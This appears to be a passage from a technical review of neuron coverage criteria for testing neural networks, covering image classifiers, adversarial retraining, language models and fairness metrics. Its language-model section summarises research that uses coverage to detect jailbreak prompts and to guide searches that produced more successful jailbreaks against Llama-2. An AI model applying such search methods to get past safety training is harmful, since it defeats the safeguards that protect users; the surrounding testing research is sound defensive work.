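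Natural images can also give a positive result when the task is to rank individual images instead of test suites. *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studied 11 criteria on nine models and six image datasets, and found that LSA, DSA, SNAC and NBC can help to order natural images so that the likely failures come first. Ordering images requires a score for each image, whereas surprise coverage only counts filled buckets, which can miss large differences between images. On VGG-16, the Tianjin team found that many adversarial images had higher surprise values than natural ones, but the values were so close together that they filled only a few buckets. So surprise may be useful for deciding which images to label first even if surprise coverage cannot rank suites.

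Wang and colleagues also found that criteria based on relationships between neurons, such as paths through the network, measured variety better than criteria based on individual neurons. But the criteria's settings strongly affected the results, as in the Tianjin experiments.

Early studies were more optimistic than later ones because they did not control for suite size. They often added adversarial images to a suite and reported that coverage rose, which seemed to show that coverage was sensitive to failures. Chen and colleagues repeated this with KMNC on ResNet-20 and found that adding natural images raised coverage slightly more. Coverage was 58.5% for 5,000 natural images, 63.8% after they added 5,000 adversarial images, and 64.5% if they added 5,000 more natural images instead. Suite size does not explain why the later studies disagree with each other, since all the main experiments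 here compared suites of equal size.

The way failures are counted can also change the result. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted every misclassified image separately, as most studies do, and found that neither coverage nor diversity correlated significantly with the misclassification rate. Geometric diversity showed a significant correlation only when they counted distinct faults. This makes sense because a varied suite should expose more kinds of fault but would not necessarily contain a higher proportion of difficult images.

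Testers who have no correct labels need another definition of failure. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and count a failure if the output differs from what they expected. For example, an image classifier should give a photograph the same label after a slight change in brightness. *Evaluating the effectiveness of neuron coverage metrics* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025) examined common coverage criteria in this setting. Its correlation analysis showed that some criteria are useful measures of how comprehensive a test set is, but its analysis of invariability found the same criteria not robust enough. A tester without labels might therefore use coverage to look for gaps in a test set, but should not rely on a small difference in score to choose between two sets.

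## Retraining models on coverage-guided inputs

Developers hoped to make models more robust by retraining them on the failures that high-coverage tests find. Early studies reported gains, but these do not show that coverage was responsible, because training on almost any altered images may help a model with similar images. According to Yan and colleagues, *DeepXplore* reported accuracy gains of up to 3% from retraining, and the paper that introduced surprise adequacy reported gains of up to 77.5% on adversarial examples. In *CAGFuzz* (2019), retraining on images generated with the help of neuron coverage also improved accuracy.

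### The retraining loop

Many studies run the coverage-guided search with a tool called DeepHunter. With retraining added, the full loop is:

1. Start with seed images whose correct labels are known.
2. Transform a seed at random. DeepHunter can change its contrast or brightness, blur it, add noise, or shift, scale, shear or rotate it.
3. Discard the new image if it differs so much from the seed that the label may no longer apply.
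4. Run the model on the new image and measure coverage. If coverage rises, keep the image as a seed for further transformations. If the model mislabels the image, record a failure.
5. Add the failures to the training data, with the labels of their original seeds, and retrain the model.
6. Attack the retrained model and compare its accuracy with that of the original.

Some studies add an image that causes a failure to the training data only if it also raises coverage. Whether or not a study does this, coverage affects only which images the tool keeps. Without coverage, the loop would still transform images, find failures and retrain the model.

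### Adversarial training

The usual alternative is adversarial training by projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack from earlier experiments. PGD starts from a random point near the image x and repeats one step, in which s is the step size and ε the largest change allowed to any pixel:

x′ ← clip(x′ + s × sign(gradient of the loss at x′), x − ε, x + ε)

The gradient gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. If a step moves a pixel outside its allowed range, the clip function sets it to the nearest end of that range. For example, if a pixel starts at 0.50 and ε is 0.03, PGD can move it anywhere between 0.47 and 0.53.

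Adversarial training then looks for weights θ that keep the error low even on the worst image within that range:

minimise over θ: the average of max loss(θ, x + δ, y), where no pixel of δ exceeds ε

Here y is the correct label. At every training step, the procedure attacks the current version of the model and trains it on the results. Coverage-guided retraining instead uses a fixed set of images generated beforehand, so the model is not trained on new attacks as it changes. The two methods also differ in the kind of alteration, the number of altered images and the use of coverage.

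### More coverage without steadily more robustness

Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches on eight image classifiers: LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 for MNIST digits, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 photographs, and three convolutional networks for SVHN house numbers. They used the coverage-guided techniques of *DeepXplore*, *DeepGauge*, DeepHunter and surprise adequacy, and two gradient attacks, PGD and CW.

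In one experiment, researchers added the images that raised coverage most to the training data, 250 at a time, and retrained the model on each of the ten enlarged sets. Coverage grew with the training set, but when they attacked the retrained models, none of the eleven measures they calculated improved steadily. These measures included the share of attacks that succeeded, the model's confidence in its wrong answers, and the size of the changes that fooled it.

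Steady improvement is a strict test because the 2,500 added images amount to about 4% of MNIST's training data, and randomness in retraining could easily hide a small benefit at some of the ten steps. The correlations are better evidence. Across all models and datasets, Kendall's tau between coverage and the share of successful attacks was between −0.2 and 0.2 for every criterion, and the correlations with all eleven measures stayed between −0.4 and 0.4. This agrees with Dong and colleagues' earlier finding that changes in coverage and changes in robustness after retraining did not rise together.

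### Finding failures without raising coverage

Yan and colleagues also generated 1,000 images per model with DeepHunter and another 1,000 with PGD. Seven of the eight models misclassified at least 99.8% of the PGD images, while the success rate of DeepHunter's images ranged from 62% to 94%. On VGG-16, DeepHunter had the higher success rate (94.4% against 88.7% for PGD).

DeepHunter's images also differed more from the originals than PGD's did. On SVHN, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 0.7, compared with 0.031 for PGD, and on MNIST it averaged nearly 1, compared with 0.3. Yan and colleagues liken testing with such images to giving a program input that violates its preconditions. But they acknowledge that the largest pixel change is a poor measure for shifts and rotations. Moving a white digit by one pixel turns some black pixels white, which is the largest change possible, yet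 a person would hardly notice. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter's average is above 3, which is impossible if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the hundredfold difference from PGD may partly reflect a difference in scale.

Adding PGD images to a test suite raised most coverage scores quickly before they levelled off. Yan and colleagues then changed the gradient attacks to limit the change in coverage while trying to fool the model, and the attacks still succeeded almost every time. An image can therefore fool the model without raising coverage, so a tool that keeps only coverage-raising images would discard many images that fool the model.

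### Protection against one kind of attack

The central experiment compared models retrained on coverage-guided images with PGD-trained models. The table gives their accuracy (in %) on DeepHunter's images and under PGD attack. The original accuracies are calculated from the changes Yan and colleagues report.

| Model | DeepHunter images: original | After coverage-guided retraining | After PGD training | PGD attack: original | After coverage-guided retraining | After PGD training |
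|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 87.9 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 0 | 0 | 19.2 |
| LeNet-4 | 87.8 | 90.1 | 88.9 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 |
| LeNet-5 | 89.9 | 91.0 | 90.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 30.5 |
| VGG-16 | 57.3 | 9.9 | 55.9 | 1.2 | 10.0 | 40.9 |
| ResNet-20 | 59.1 | 60.5 | 57.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 36.6 |
| SVHN network 1 | 76.1 | 83.0 | 71.3 | 0 | 0 | 46.6 |
| SVHN network 2 | 71.8 | 77.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 44.6 |
| SVHN network 3 | 79.4 | 84.5 | 74.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 50.6 |

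Coverage-guided retraining of VGG-16 failed to converge. The model's accuracy fell to about 10% on every kind of image, no better than guessing among ten classes, so its apparent gain under PGD is not evidence of robustness. The other seven models improved by 1 to 7 percentage points on DeepHunter's images but remained highly vulnerable to PGD. PGD training made all eight models more robust to PGD. On DeepHunter's images, it raised accuracy slightly on MNIST and lowered it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

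Yan and colleagues conclude that each kind of retraining protects mainly against its own kind of attack. But PGD training also lowered accuracy on ordinary images, by 4 to 6 points on SVHN and 5 points on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell by about as much on SVHN and by less on CIFAR-10, so PGD training seems to have made these models somewhat less accurate in general rather than especially vulnerable to rotations or blurring.

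The DeepHunter images in this experiment must also have been much easier than those in the comparison of attacks. The original LeNet-1 misclassified 92.5% of the images in that comparison but only about 12% in this experiment, which left little room for retraining to help the MNIST models.

More importantly, the experiment has no control model retrained on images altered in the same ways but chosen without regard to coverage. Such a model might also misclassify every image under PGD, and the type of alteration alone would then explain the lack of protection.

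### The replication and its control group

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) included this control in a replication, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*. They kept the original models and datasets and added a deeper network, ResNet-56, and EuroSAT, a dataset of 27,000 higher-resolution satellite images. They also added FGSM, a one-step gradient attack, and changed the retraining procedure to resemble repeated rounds of development. In each round, the tool searched for images that the latest model misclassified, whereas Yan and colleagues selected all their images using the original model.

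Yang and colleagues divided the misclassified images into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained models on each group. The images came from the same transformations and all exposed failures, so the groups differed mainly in coverage. The models retrained on coverage-raising images did not do significantly better on any of the eleven quality measures (p-values ranged from 0.079 to 0.487).

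This is the right control, but its result is not conclusive. Yang and colleagues report only p-values for this comparison, so the size and direction of the differences are unknown. The p-values match a test that compares about 11 retrained models with 11 others, and a sample that small would probably reveal only a large difference. The experiment is therefore evidence against a large benefit from coverage, but it does not rule out a modest one.

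The replication confirmed several of the original findings. Robustness again did not rise steadily with coverage, and gradient attacks again fooled the models more often than DeepHunter did (p < 0.001). Some results differ in detail:

- Accuracy on ordinary images fell significantly after retraining of either kind. In the original study, it had risen for five of the eight models after coverage-guided retraining, by as much as 4.3 points on SVHN.
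- Training with gradient attacks significantly reduced accuracy on DeepHunter's images overall, whereas Yan and colleagues had found slight gains on MNIST.
- The gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 could change each pixel by up to 16/255, twice the 0.031 in the original study, so the accuracies under attack are not directly comparable.

In their replication, Yang and colleagues also examined why PGD training fails to protect against DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues had attributed the failure to the different kinds of alteration, since PGD changes pixel values but cannot rotate an image. To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues split DeepHunter into a version that could only change pixel values (through contrast, brightness, noise and edits to individual pixels) and a version that could shift, scale, shear, rotate and blur images. Training with gradient attacks protected no better against the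 pixel-only version.

From this, they infer that the two methods uncover different defects "even using the same image transformations", but the transformations differ. A brightness change moves all pixels together, possibly by a large amount, whereas PGD moves each pixel separately within a narrow limit. With a limit of 0.03, PGD training never includes an image in which every pixel is 0.2 brighter. The size and pattern of the changes could therefore explain the missing protection, even if rotation does not.

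### Person detection with and without coverage

Pavlitskaya, Yıkmış and Zöllner (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?*, made a similar comparison on a task closer to practical use. They trained YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around objects, on 10,000 photographs of crowds and reserved another 5,000 for finding failures.

They measured quality by mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the network finds most of the people and draws few false boxes. An altered image counted as a failure if its mAP was at most 60% of the original image's, or at most 30% in a stricter version. In some runs, the altered image also had to have higher coverage than the original. For coverage, they tried neuron coverage, NBC, SNAC, and NBC combined with SNAC.

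The team applied natural and adversarial alterations to the images. The natural ones changed brightness, colour and sharpness, or flipped, shifted, scaled and cropped the image. The adversarial ones came from Daedalus, an attack that makes a detector output many densely packed false boxes. For each kind of alteration, the team retrained eight models with a coverage condition and two without. The table gives the average improvement in mAP over the original model. The corrupted images contain standard disturbances that the team did not use to find failures.

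| Retrained on | Tested on | With coverage | Without coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural alterations | Unaltered images | 26.3% | 25.9% |
| Natural alterations | Adversarial images | 60.3% | 63.5% |
| Natural alterations | Corrupted images | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial alterations | Unaltered images | 26.4% | 27.2% |
| Adversarial alterations | Adversarial images | 63.5% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial alterations | Corrupted images | 35.9% | 36.4% |

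Retraining helped considerably, but the coverage condition brought no significant gain. It did slightly better in only one of the six comparisons. The differences are small in absolute terms. The original model's mAP on adversarial images was 28.7%, so a relative improvement of 63.5% instead of 60.3% is a difference of about one percentage point.

These results don't show that coverage does harm either. The two models retrained on natural alterations without a coverage condition improved by 58% and 69% on adversarial images, a larger gap than the one between the averages in the table. The models without the condition may also have trained on more images, because an extra condition can only reduce the number of failures that qualify.

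Unlike the classifiers of Yan and colleagues, the person detector became much more robust to adversarial images after training only on natural alterations. One possible reason is that Pavlitskaya and colleagues prepared the adversarial test images in advance instead of attacking each retrained model afresh. An attack designed for one set of weights often works less well on another. The extra data may also have helped, since the retraining set included photographs that the original model had never seen. The detector also improved by about 26% on unaltered images, which suggests that the benefit was not limited to robustness.

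### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most favourable recent result for a coverage criterion comes from *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025), which proposes a different way to select adversarial images and compares it with coverage criteria and random selection. The experiment used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 models trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with adversarial images generated by FGSM and JSMA. Each method ranked 90% of these images, and the models were retrained on the ones it selected. The change in accuracy was then measured on the remaining 10%. Random selection was a suitable control because every method chose from the same pool.

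Averaged over the 24 reported results, the gains in accuracy were as follows:

| Selection method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.9 points |
| Random selection | 11.7 points |
| NBC | 11.0 points |
| The paper's own method | 8.8 points |
| DSA | 0.8 points |

Neuron coverage beat random selection in 18 of the 24 results, but these results are not independent. They cover only eight combinations of dataset, model and attack, each repeated with three different settings for the paper's own method, which neuron coverage does not use. When the results are averaged within each combination, neuron coverage is ahead in six of the eight. If the two methods were equally good, it would be ahead in at least six about one time in seven. Neuron coverage may have a small advantage on these simple datasets, but the advantage does not extend to coverage criteria in general, since NBC beat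 random selection in only 10 of the 24 results. The test images also came from the same attacks as the training images, so the experiment does not measure protection against new attacks.

In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) report much larger gains. They compared seven coverage criteria and three ways of selecting seeds on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 and a German traffic sign dataset. The transformations included fog, rain, blur and changes in brightness. When they retrained a model on failures found with one criterion and tested it on failures found with the others, average accuracy rose from 2.8% to 80.4%.

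The starting point is so low because the original model, by definition, got these test images wrong. The seeds also came from the test set, and the campaigns for different criteria shared them, so a retrained model may have seen another version of the same photograph during training. That would make the gain look larger. This overlap also affects the check that retraining did not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test images, because the retraining data included altered copies of many of them.

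Comparisons between the seven criteria are more reliable because all of them had this advantage. They produced nearly the same gains, but the gains depended heavily on how the tool selected seeds. On CIFAR-100, the average gain was 84 points when the tool limited how often it could reuse each seed, and 60 points lower when it kept returning to recently altered images. Theectional strategy of returning to recent images found failures from only about a tenth of the CIFAR-100 seeds, and retraining on those failures lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 43 points.

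Vekariya and colleagues therefore recommend varied seeds and a fast criterion. The fastest of the seven, which measures how far images lie from the centre of their class in the network's final layer, took about two hours per run on average, compared with more than two days for KMNC. The choice among these criteria made little difference to robustness, but every run used some form of coverage guidance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tool needed coverage at all.

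Wang and colleagues' *RobOT* method targets robustness directly instead of using coverage. They reported a 67% increase in adversarial robustness, more than they got with DeepGini, which selects images on which the model is uncertain. According to *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024), the *RobOT* team found in later experiments that their measure also guided the generation of new test images better than existing techniques did.

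## Coverage and adversarial failures in language models

In image classifiers, coverage reflects how varied a test suite is more reliably than it reflects how many failures the suite contains. Since 2022, several studies have examined whether this also holds for text. Researchers first had to decide what to measure, because a neuron in a language model produces a separate output for every word or part of a word.

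### Choosing neurons and tokens in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers, its hidden state h. The hidden states pass through a stack of blocks, each with two parts:

h′ = attention(h) + h

next h = feed-forward(h′) + h′

The attention part moves information between tokens. It has several heads, and each head calculates how much weight to give one token when processing another. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately with two ordinary layers of neurons. A sentence of 20 tokens therefore produces 20 outputs per neuron, and the tester must decide which of them to use.

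Sekhon, Ji and colleagues (2022) counted every position separately in *White-box Testing of NLP models with Mask Neuron Coverage*. Their neurons were the hidden values at each position and the attention weights between each pair of positions. For BERT, an early Google transformer, and texts of up to 128 tokens, this gives 128 × 768 × 13, or about 1.3 million, hidden values and 128 × 128 × 12 × 12, or about 2.4 million, attention weights. (The paper reports 0.1 million hidden values, which is the number for one layer.) To reduce the total, they trained a filter to find the words and word pairs that mattered for the task, and ignored the rest.

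In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) instead averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text. They used the outputs of the attention heads, before and after the layer combines them, and the outputs of both feed-forward layers. Averaging gives one number per neuron but can hide short peaks. If a neuron outputs 2 for one token of a 20-token text and 0 for the rest, its average is 0.1, too low to count as active at a threshold of 0.25.

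*LeCov* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes a criterion that counts a neuron as covered if its activation exceeds the threshold at any step while the model generates its answer, and a stricter one that requires several steps. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses a single position, the last token of the query. In a model that generates text one token at a time, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole query.

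### Criteria that become too costly

Neuron coverage (NC) stores one yes-or-no value per neuron, which is manageable even in a large model. NLC uses a covariance for every pair of neurons in a layer, so a layer with 4,096 outputs needs a matrix with about 16.8 million entries. The amount of data to track grows much faster for criteria based on paths through the network. Three layers of 768 neurons each contain about 453 million paths, and each path has eight possible combinations of active and inactive neurons.

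KMNC, NBC and SNAC are resource-intensive because they need each neuron's range on the training data. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 queries, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data, so they left these criteria out. Ren and colleagues included them but estimated the ranges from far less text than the models were trained on. The resulting ranges seem too narrow. In their main experiment, 5,000 ordinary test texts crossed 45% to 50% of the boundaries that NBC counts, so an output outside the range was weak evidence of rare behaviour.

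### Errors compared with harmless noise

Ren and colleagues studied transformers that encode text, generate it or do both. They list six models but give detailed results for one of each kind: BERT (110 million parameters), Llama-2 (7 billion) and T5 (220 million). Of the six tasks, four were classification: identifying a news story's topic, judging a film review's sentiment, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarisation.

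They tested seven criteria: NC, KMNC, NBC, SNAC, NLC, a variant of NLC that discards any input that would lower the score, and causality-aware coverage. The last uses activations to estimate which connections between neurons carry an influence, and reports the share of connections found. NC and KMNC had three settings each, which made 11 versions of the criteria and 33 configurations across three models.

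For the classification tasks, the team started with 5,000 texts that the model classified correctly. They made an adversarial version of each text by misspelling or replacing words until the model's answer changed. They also made noisy versions with similar alterations that left the answer unchanged. They then measured how much coverage rose when they added either set to the original texts.

Without the noisy texts, this experiment would have looked like a success for coverage. Adding adversarial texts raised Llama-2's NBC from 0.45 to between 0.62 and 0.68, depending on the attack. But as with images, new inputs can raise coverage whether or not the model gets them wrong. The noisy texts show how much of the increase occurs without errors. These are the increases in percentage points, averaged over the three kinds of transformer:

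| Criterion | Noisy texts added | Adversarial texts added |
|---|---|---|
| NC, t = 0.75 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| KMNC, k = 100 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| NBC | 20.6 | 20.6 |
| SNAC | 20.6 | 21.2 |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Ren and colleagues report that adversarial texts increased coverage by only 0.32% more than noisy texts did. Their running text gives this difference as 0.28%, and the average increases in their results table (4.8 percentage points for adversarial texts and 4.6 for noisy ones) differ by 0.23 points. By any of these figures, noise alone accounts for nearly all of the increase.

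The small difference is probably not just chance. Of the 26 comparisons for which the team could calculate a p-value, 16 showed a significantly larger coverage increase for adversarial texts. None of the 16 involved NLC or its variant. But a tester cannot tell from a 20-point rise in coverage whether the new texts expose errors. The small difference might also have another cause, such as attacks altering more words than the noise did.

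### Variety of texts and categories

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with two other suites, one of the same size and one larger, each made from slightly altered copies of a small sample. A good criterion should score the originals highest and the smaller suite of copies lowest. This ordering held in 26 of 33 configurations for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation, or 44 of 55 in total (the paper says 44 of 56).

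NBC, SNAC and causality-aware coverage always gave the expected order. NC failed mainly at low thresholds, where nearly every neuron was already active. NLC and its variant were unreliable, which the team attributes partly to the variant's dependence on input order.

A criterion can match part of the expected order just by responding to suite size, since the larger suite of copies should score higher than the smaller one. Comparing the originals with the larger suite of copies is more informative, and the originals scored higher in 30 of the 33 classification configurations. Yuan and colleagues found the opposite for most older criteria in image models, where a large set of noisy copies often scored highest. Averaging over tokens may explain the difference, because changing one word in a long text barely changes the average.

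The suites in this experiment differed greatly in variety. Coverage may be much less useful for choosing between two suites of ordinary, distinct texts, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues found for natural images.

To test category diversity, which the paper also calls "sample fairness", the team compared suites of 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split equally between two categories. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. Size again explains part of the result, but the two-category suite scored higher than the one-category suite of the same size in 31 configurations. On Llama-2, for example, NBC was 0.45 with two categories and 0.33 with one. This matches the finding for image models that NC rises with the number of classes in a suite.

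### Generating adversarial texts

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide the search for adversarial texts. Starting from 1,000 texts, they generated 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The guided searches kept any altered text that raised coverage and altered it again.

| Guidance | Adversarial texts out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
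| NC | 1,604 |
| NBC | 1,815 |
| SNAC | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Combining the three criteria therefore gained 4.56 percentage points, as the abstract states. The introduction gives 3.35%, which matches none of these results. NC alone added only 15 adversarial texts, a difference that chance could easily explain. In translation and summarisation, the altered inputs reduced BLEU, a score for overlap with a reference text, by 7.11% with random changes and by 10.65% with all three criteria.

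These gains may not come from coverage. The random baseline appears to alter only the original texts, whereas the guided search also alters texts it has already changed, so changes can build up until the model's answer flips. A fairer baseline would keep the same number of altered texts for further changes, but choose them at random. The guided search also takes extra time, more than two hours with all three criteria on the generation tasks. The paper doesn't report how long random changes take, so it is unclear which method finds more adversarial texts per hour.

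Xie and colleagues still found a benefit from coverage guidance when the baseline kept altered prompts at random. On one set of factual questions, Llama-2-7B failed 86% of the tests guided by one of their neuron criteria, compared with 60% of the random ones. But their alterations included deleting and swapping words, which can change a question's meaning. If garbled questions produce unusual activations, a search for higher coverage will favour them, and some of the extra failures may be wrong answers to questions that no longer made sense.

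### Ordinary, reworded and jailbreak queries

Zhou and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about coverage. They studied jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content that its safety training teaches it to refuse. They set three requirements for a useful criterion:

1. Rewording queries that are already in the suite should add little coverage.
2. Jailbreak queries should add a lot of coverage.
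3. The results should be similar across models.

They tested NC, TKNC, TKNP, NLC and TensorFuzz coverage (TFC), which clusters similar activations and counts the clusters. The models were OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it, whose names include their approximate parameter counts.

Each experiment began with 1,500 ordinary queries. The team then added 500 reworded queries, 500 plainly worded harmful requests or 500 jailbreak queries. They also replaced 500 of the ordinary queries with jailbreak queries, which kept the suite the same size. The table gives the percentage change in coverage for the attention layers, averaged over the four models:

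| Criterion | Reworded queries added | Plain harmful requests added | Jailbreak queries added | Jailbreak queries replacing ordinary ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | 3.16 | 6.23 | 15.23 | 10.67 |
| TKNC | 7.50 | 11.31 | 17.37 | 5.57 |
| TKNP | 33.02 | 24.58 | 32.99 | −0.26 |
| TFC | 24.09 | 23.33 | 45.88 | 15.93 |
| NLC | 2.77 | 1.68 | 44.03 | 40.99 |

TKNP grew by about a third for both reworded queries and jailbreaks, as did the test suite, because even with k = 1 it again amounted to a count of inputs. Zhou and colleagues judge NC and TKNC the most effective criteria overall. NLC separated reworded queries from jailbreaks even more clearly on average, but its growth on jailbreaks ranged from 5% for Llama-2 to 109% for OPT.

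The result for neuron coverage (NC) depends on which layer and token the tester measures. In the feed-forward layers, adding jailbreak queries raised NC by only 2.96%, and replacing ordinary queries with them lowered it by about 0.5% on average. In the three larger models, the difference between jailbreaks and reworded queries shrank as the model generated its answer, so the last token of the query was the best place to measure.

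Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to detect jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each block. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% across three models. In a small trial on Llama-2, they also used coverage to choose which prompts to develop further. By the fifth round, this had produced 32 successful jailbreaks, compared with 12 when they chose at random.

### Recognising a query and measuring robustness

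These results are compatible with those of Ren and colleagues because the two studies compared different kinds of input. An adversarial text in the 2026 study differs from the original by a few letters or words, and its noisy counterpart has similar alterations. A jailbreak query often has an unusual format and instructions that no ordinary query contains, so coverage can rise because the format is new, whether or not the attack succeeds.

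OPT and Pythia provide some evidence for this explanation. Neither model had safety training for a jailbreak to overcome, yet adding jailbreak queries raised Pythia's NC by 24%, the largest increase of the four models. A direct test would put harmless requests into the jailbreak formats. If coverage rose just as much, it would be detecting the format rather than the failure.

*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) strengthens the case with the reverse setup, in which the initial suites contained harmful prompts and harmless ones were new. Adding harmless prompts raised coverage, averaged over the same five criteria, by 21.56% on one benchmark and 43.26% on another, while adding successful jailbreaks raised it by only 9.60% and 12.89%. The type of query that raises coverage most thus depends on what the suite already contains.

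Wei and colleagues propose measuring only the activity related to harmful content. They run 100 harmful prompts through the model, find the 64 directions in which the hidden states vary most, and calculate coverage along those directions. Harmless prompts then add only 0.76% and 2.68% to coverage, while jailbreaks add 7.67% and 17.89%. But the score depends on which harms the 100 prompts represent. When they came from two categories of harm, a test suite from other categories scored 25% lower than one from the same two. A tester could therefore undervalue prompts that reveal a new kind of harm.

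Even a perfect jailbreak detector would not measure a model's robustness. It could work equally well on a model that refuses every jailbreak and one that always complies, because both could process jailbreak prompts differently from ordinary queries.

Ren et al. and Zhou et al. both compare test suites within each model, so neither shows whether models with higher coverage resist attacks better. The raw NC scores in the jailbreak study also can't be compared between models, because the activation threshold ranged from 0.1 for OPT to 50 for Gemma.

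The evidence also comes from fairly small and old models. Ren and colleagues give detailed results for models from 2018 to 2023 with at most 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues tested models with 7 and 13 billion. The newest models in these experiments, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, date from 2024. None of the models was trained to write out long reasoning before answering, as many newer models are, so it is unknown whether the last token of the query would still be the best place to measure coverage in those newer models.

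## Coverage and fairness before and after bias mitigation

A model can be hard to attack and still make different decisions for men and women. Researchers often test individual fairness by changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, race or age, and checking whether the decision changes. Robustness tests are similar, except that researchers change a few pixels and check the label. One might therefore expect coverage to be about as informative for fairness as for robustness, but there is much less evidence on fairness. In their survey of 89 papers, Guo and colleagues count only two studies that correlate coverage with fairness and one that compares coverage before and after bias mitigation.

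### Group and individual fairness

Group fairness means that a model treats different groups equally, for example by approving similar shares of men and women for loans. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar decisions. In *Contexts Matter*, Du and Chen (2024) reviewed 53 papers on fairness testing and found that individual fairness appeared at least three times as often as group fairness.

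In the formulas below, A is the sensitive attribute, with 0 for the privileged group and 1 for the other group. Y is the correct outcome, Ŷ is the model's prediction, and the value 1 stands for the favourable outcome, such as a loan. Statistical parity difference (SPD) compares how often the two groups get that outcome:

SPD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Disparate impact (DI) divides the lower of these two rates by the higher one:

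DI = lower rate / higher rate

If a bank's model approves 80% of men and 60% of women, SPD is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and DI is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Liu (2025), in the lecture slides *人工智能模型的公平性测试* ("Fairness testing of AI models"), traces DI to US employment guidelines with a threshold of 0.8, so this model would fall short. A gap can look more serious on one measure than on the other. Approval rates of 25% and 5% also give an SPD of 0.2, but a DI of only 0.2.

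Neither measure considers who deserves a loan. Equal opportunity difference (EOD) compares only the people who should get one:

EOD = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan. If 80 of the men and 60 of the women would repay, and the model approves exactly those people, EOD is 0 even though SPD is 0.2. If instead 80 of each would repay, and the model approves all 80 of those men but only 60 of those women, EOD is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Average odds difference (AOD) is the mean of this gap and the same gap among applicants who would not repay.

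Consistency measures individual fairness. It compares the prediction ŷᵢ for each person with the average prediction for the k most similar people:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) × Σᵢ |ŷᵢ − average prediction for the k nearest neighbours of i|

If the model approves an applicant and three of the five applicants most similar to them, the gap for that applicant is |1 − 0.6| = 0.4. If every applicant had a gap of that size, consistency would be 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

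The Theil index comes from the study of income inequality. Here it describes how unequally the model distributes benefits, where a person's benefit bᵢ is 2 for an undeserved approval, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved refusal. With μ as the average benefit,

Theil index = (1/n) × Σᵢ (bᵢ/μ) × ln(bᵢ/μ)

Group measures can hide discrimination between individuals, as *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) points out. Suppose half the men and half the women earn more than 40,000 a year, and a model approves only the men above that income and the women below it. It approves half of each group, so SPD is 0 and DI is 1. But changing any applicant's gender would reverse the decision.

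(The "sample fairness" of Ren and colleagues, like evenness, does not concern social groups.)

### Which direction is fairer

The measures point in different directions:

| Measure | Fairest value | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (absolute value) | 0 | less fair |
| Equal opportunity difference (absolute value) | 0 | less fair |
| Average odds difference (absolute value) | 0 | less fair |
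| Theil index | 0 | less fair |
| Disparate impact | 1 | fairer |
| Consistency | 1 | fairer |

A negative correlation with coverage therefore means that models with higher coverage are fairer when the metric is SPD, but less fair when it is consistency.

Signed differences are even easier to misread. Some software subtracts the privileged group's rate from the other group's, which gives the bank's model an SPD of −0.2. A rise from −0.2 to 0 makes the model fairer, but a further rise to 0.2 makes it unfair in the other direction. A correlation with signed values can therefore mix gains in fairness with losses.

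A model with the fairest possible scores may still be a poor one. For example, a model that refuses everyone has an SPD and an EOD of 0 and a consistency of 1, but it is useless to the bank.

### Five ways to reduce bias

Bias mitigation can change the training data, the training process or the model's outputs. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study on Correlations Between Deep Neural Network Fairness and Neuron Coverage Criteria*, examined five methods. According to Liu, they were:

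- Reweighing, which gives more weight in training to under-represented combinations of group and outcome. If half the applicants are women and half of all applicants get a loan, approved women should make up a quarter of the data. If they make up only 20%, each of them counts 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 times.
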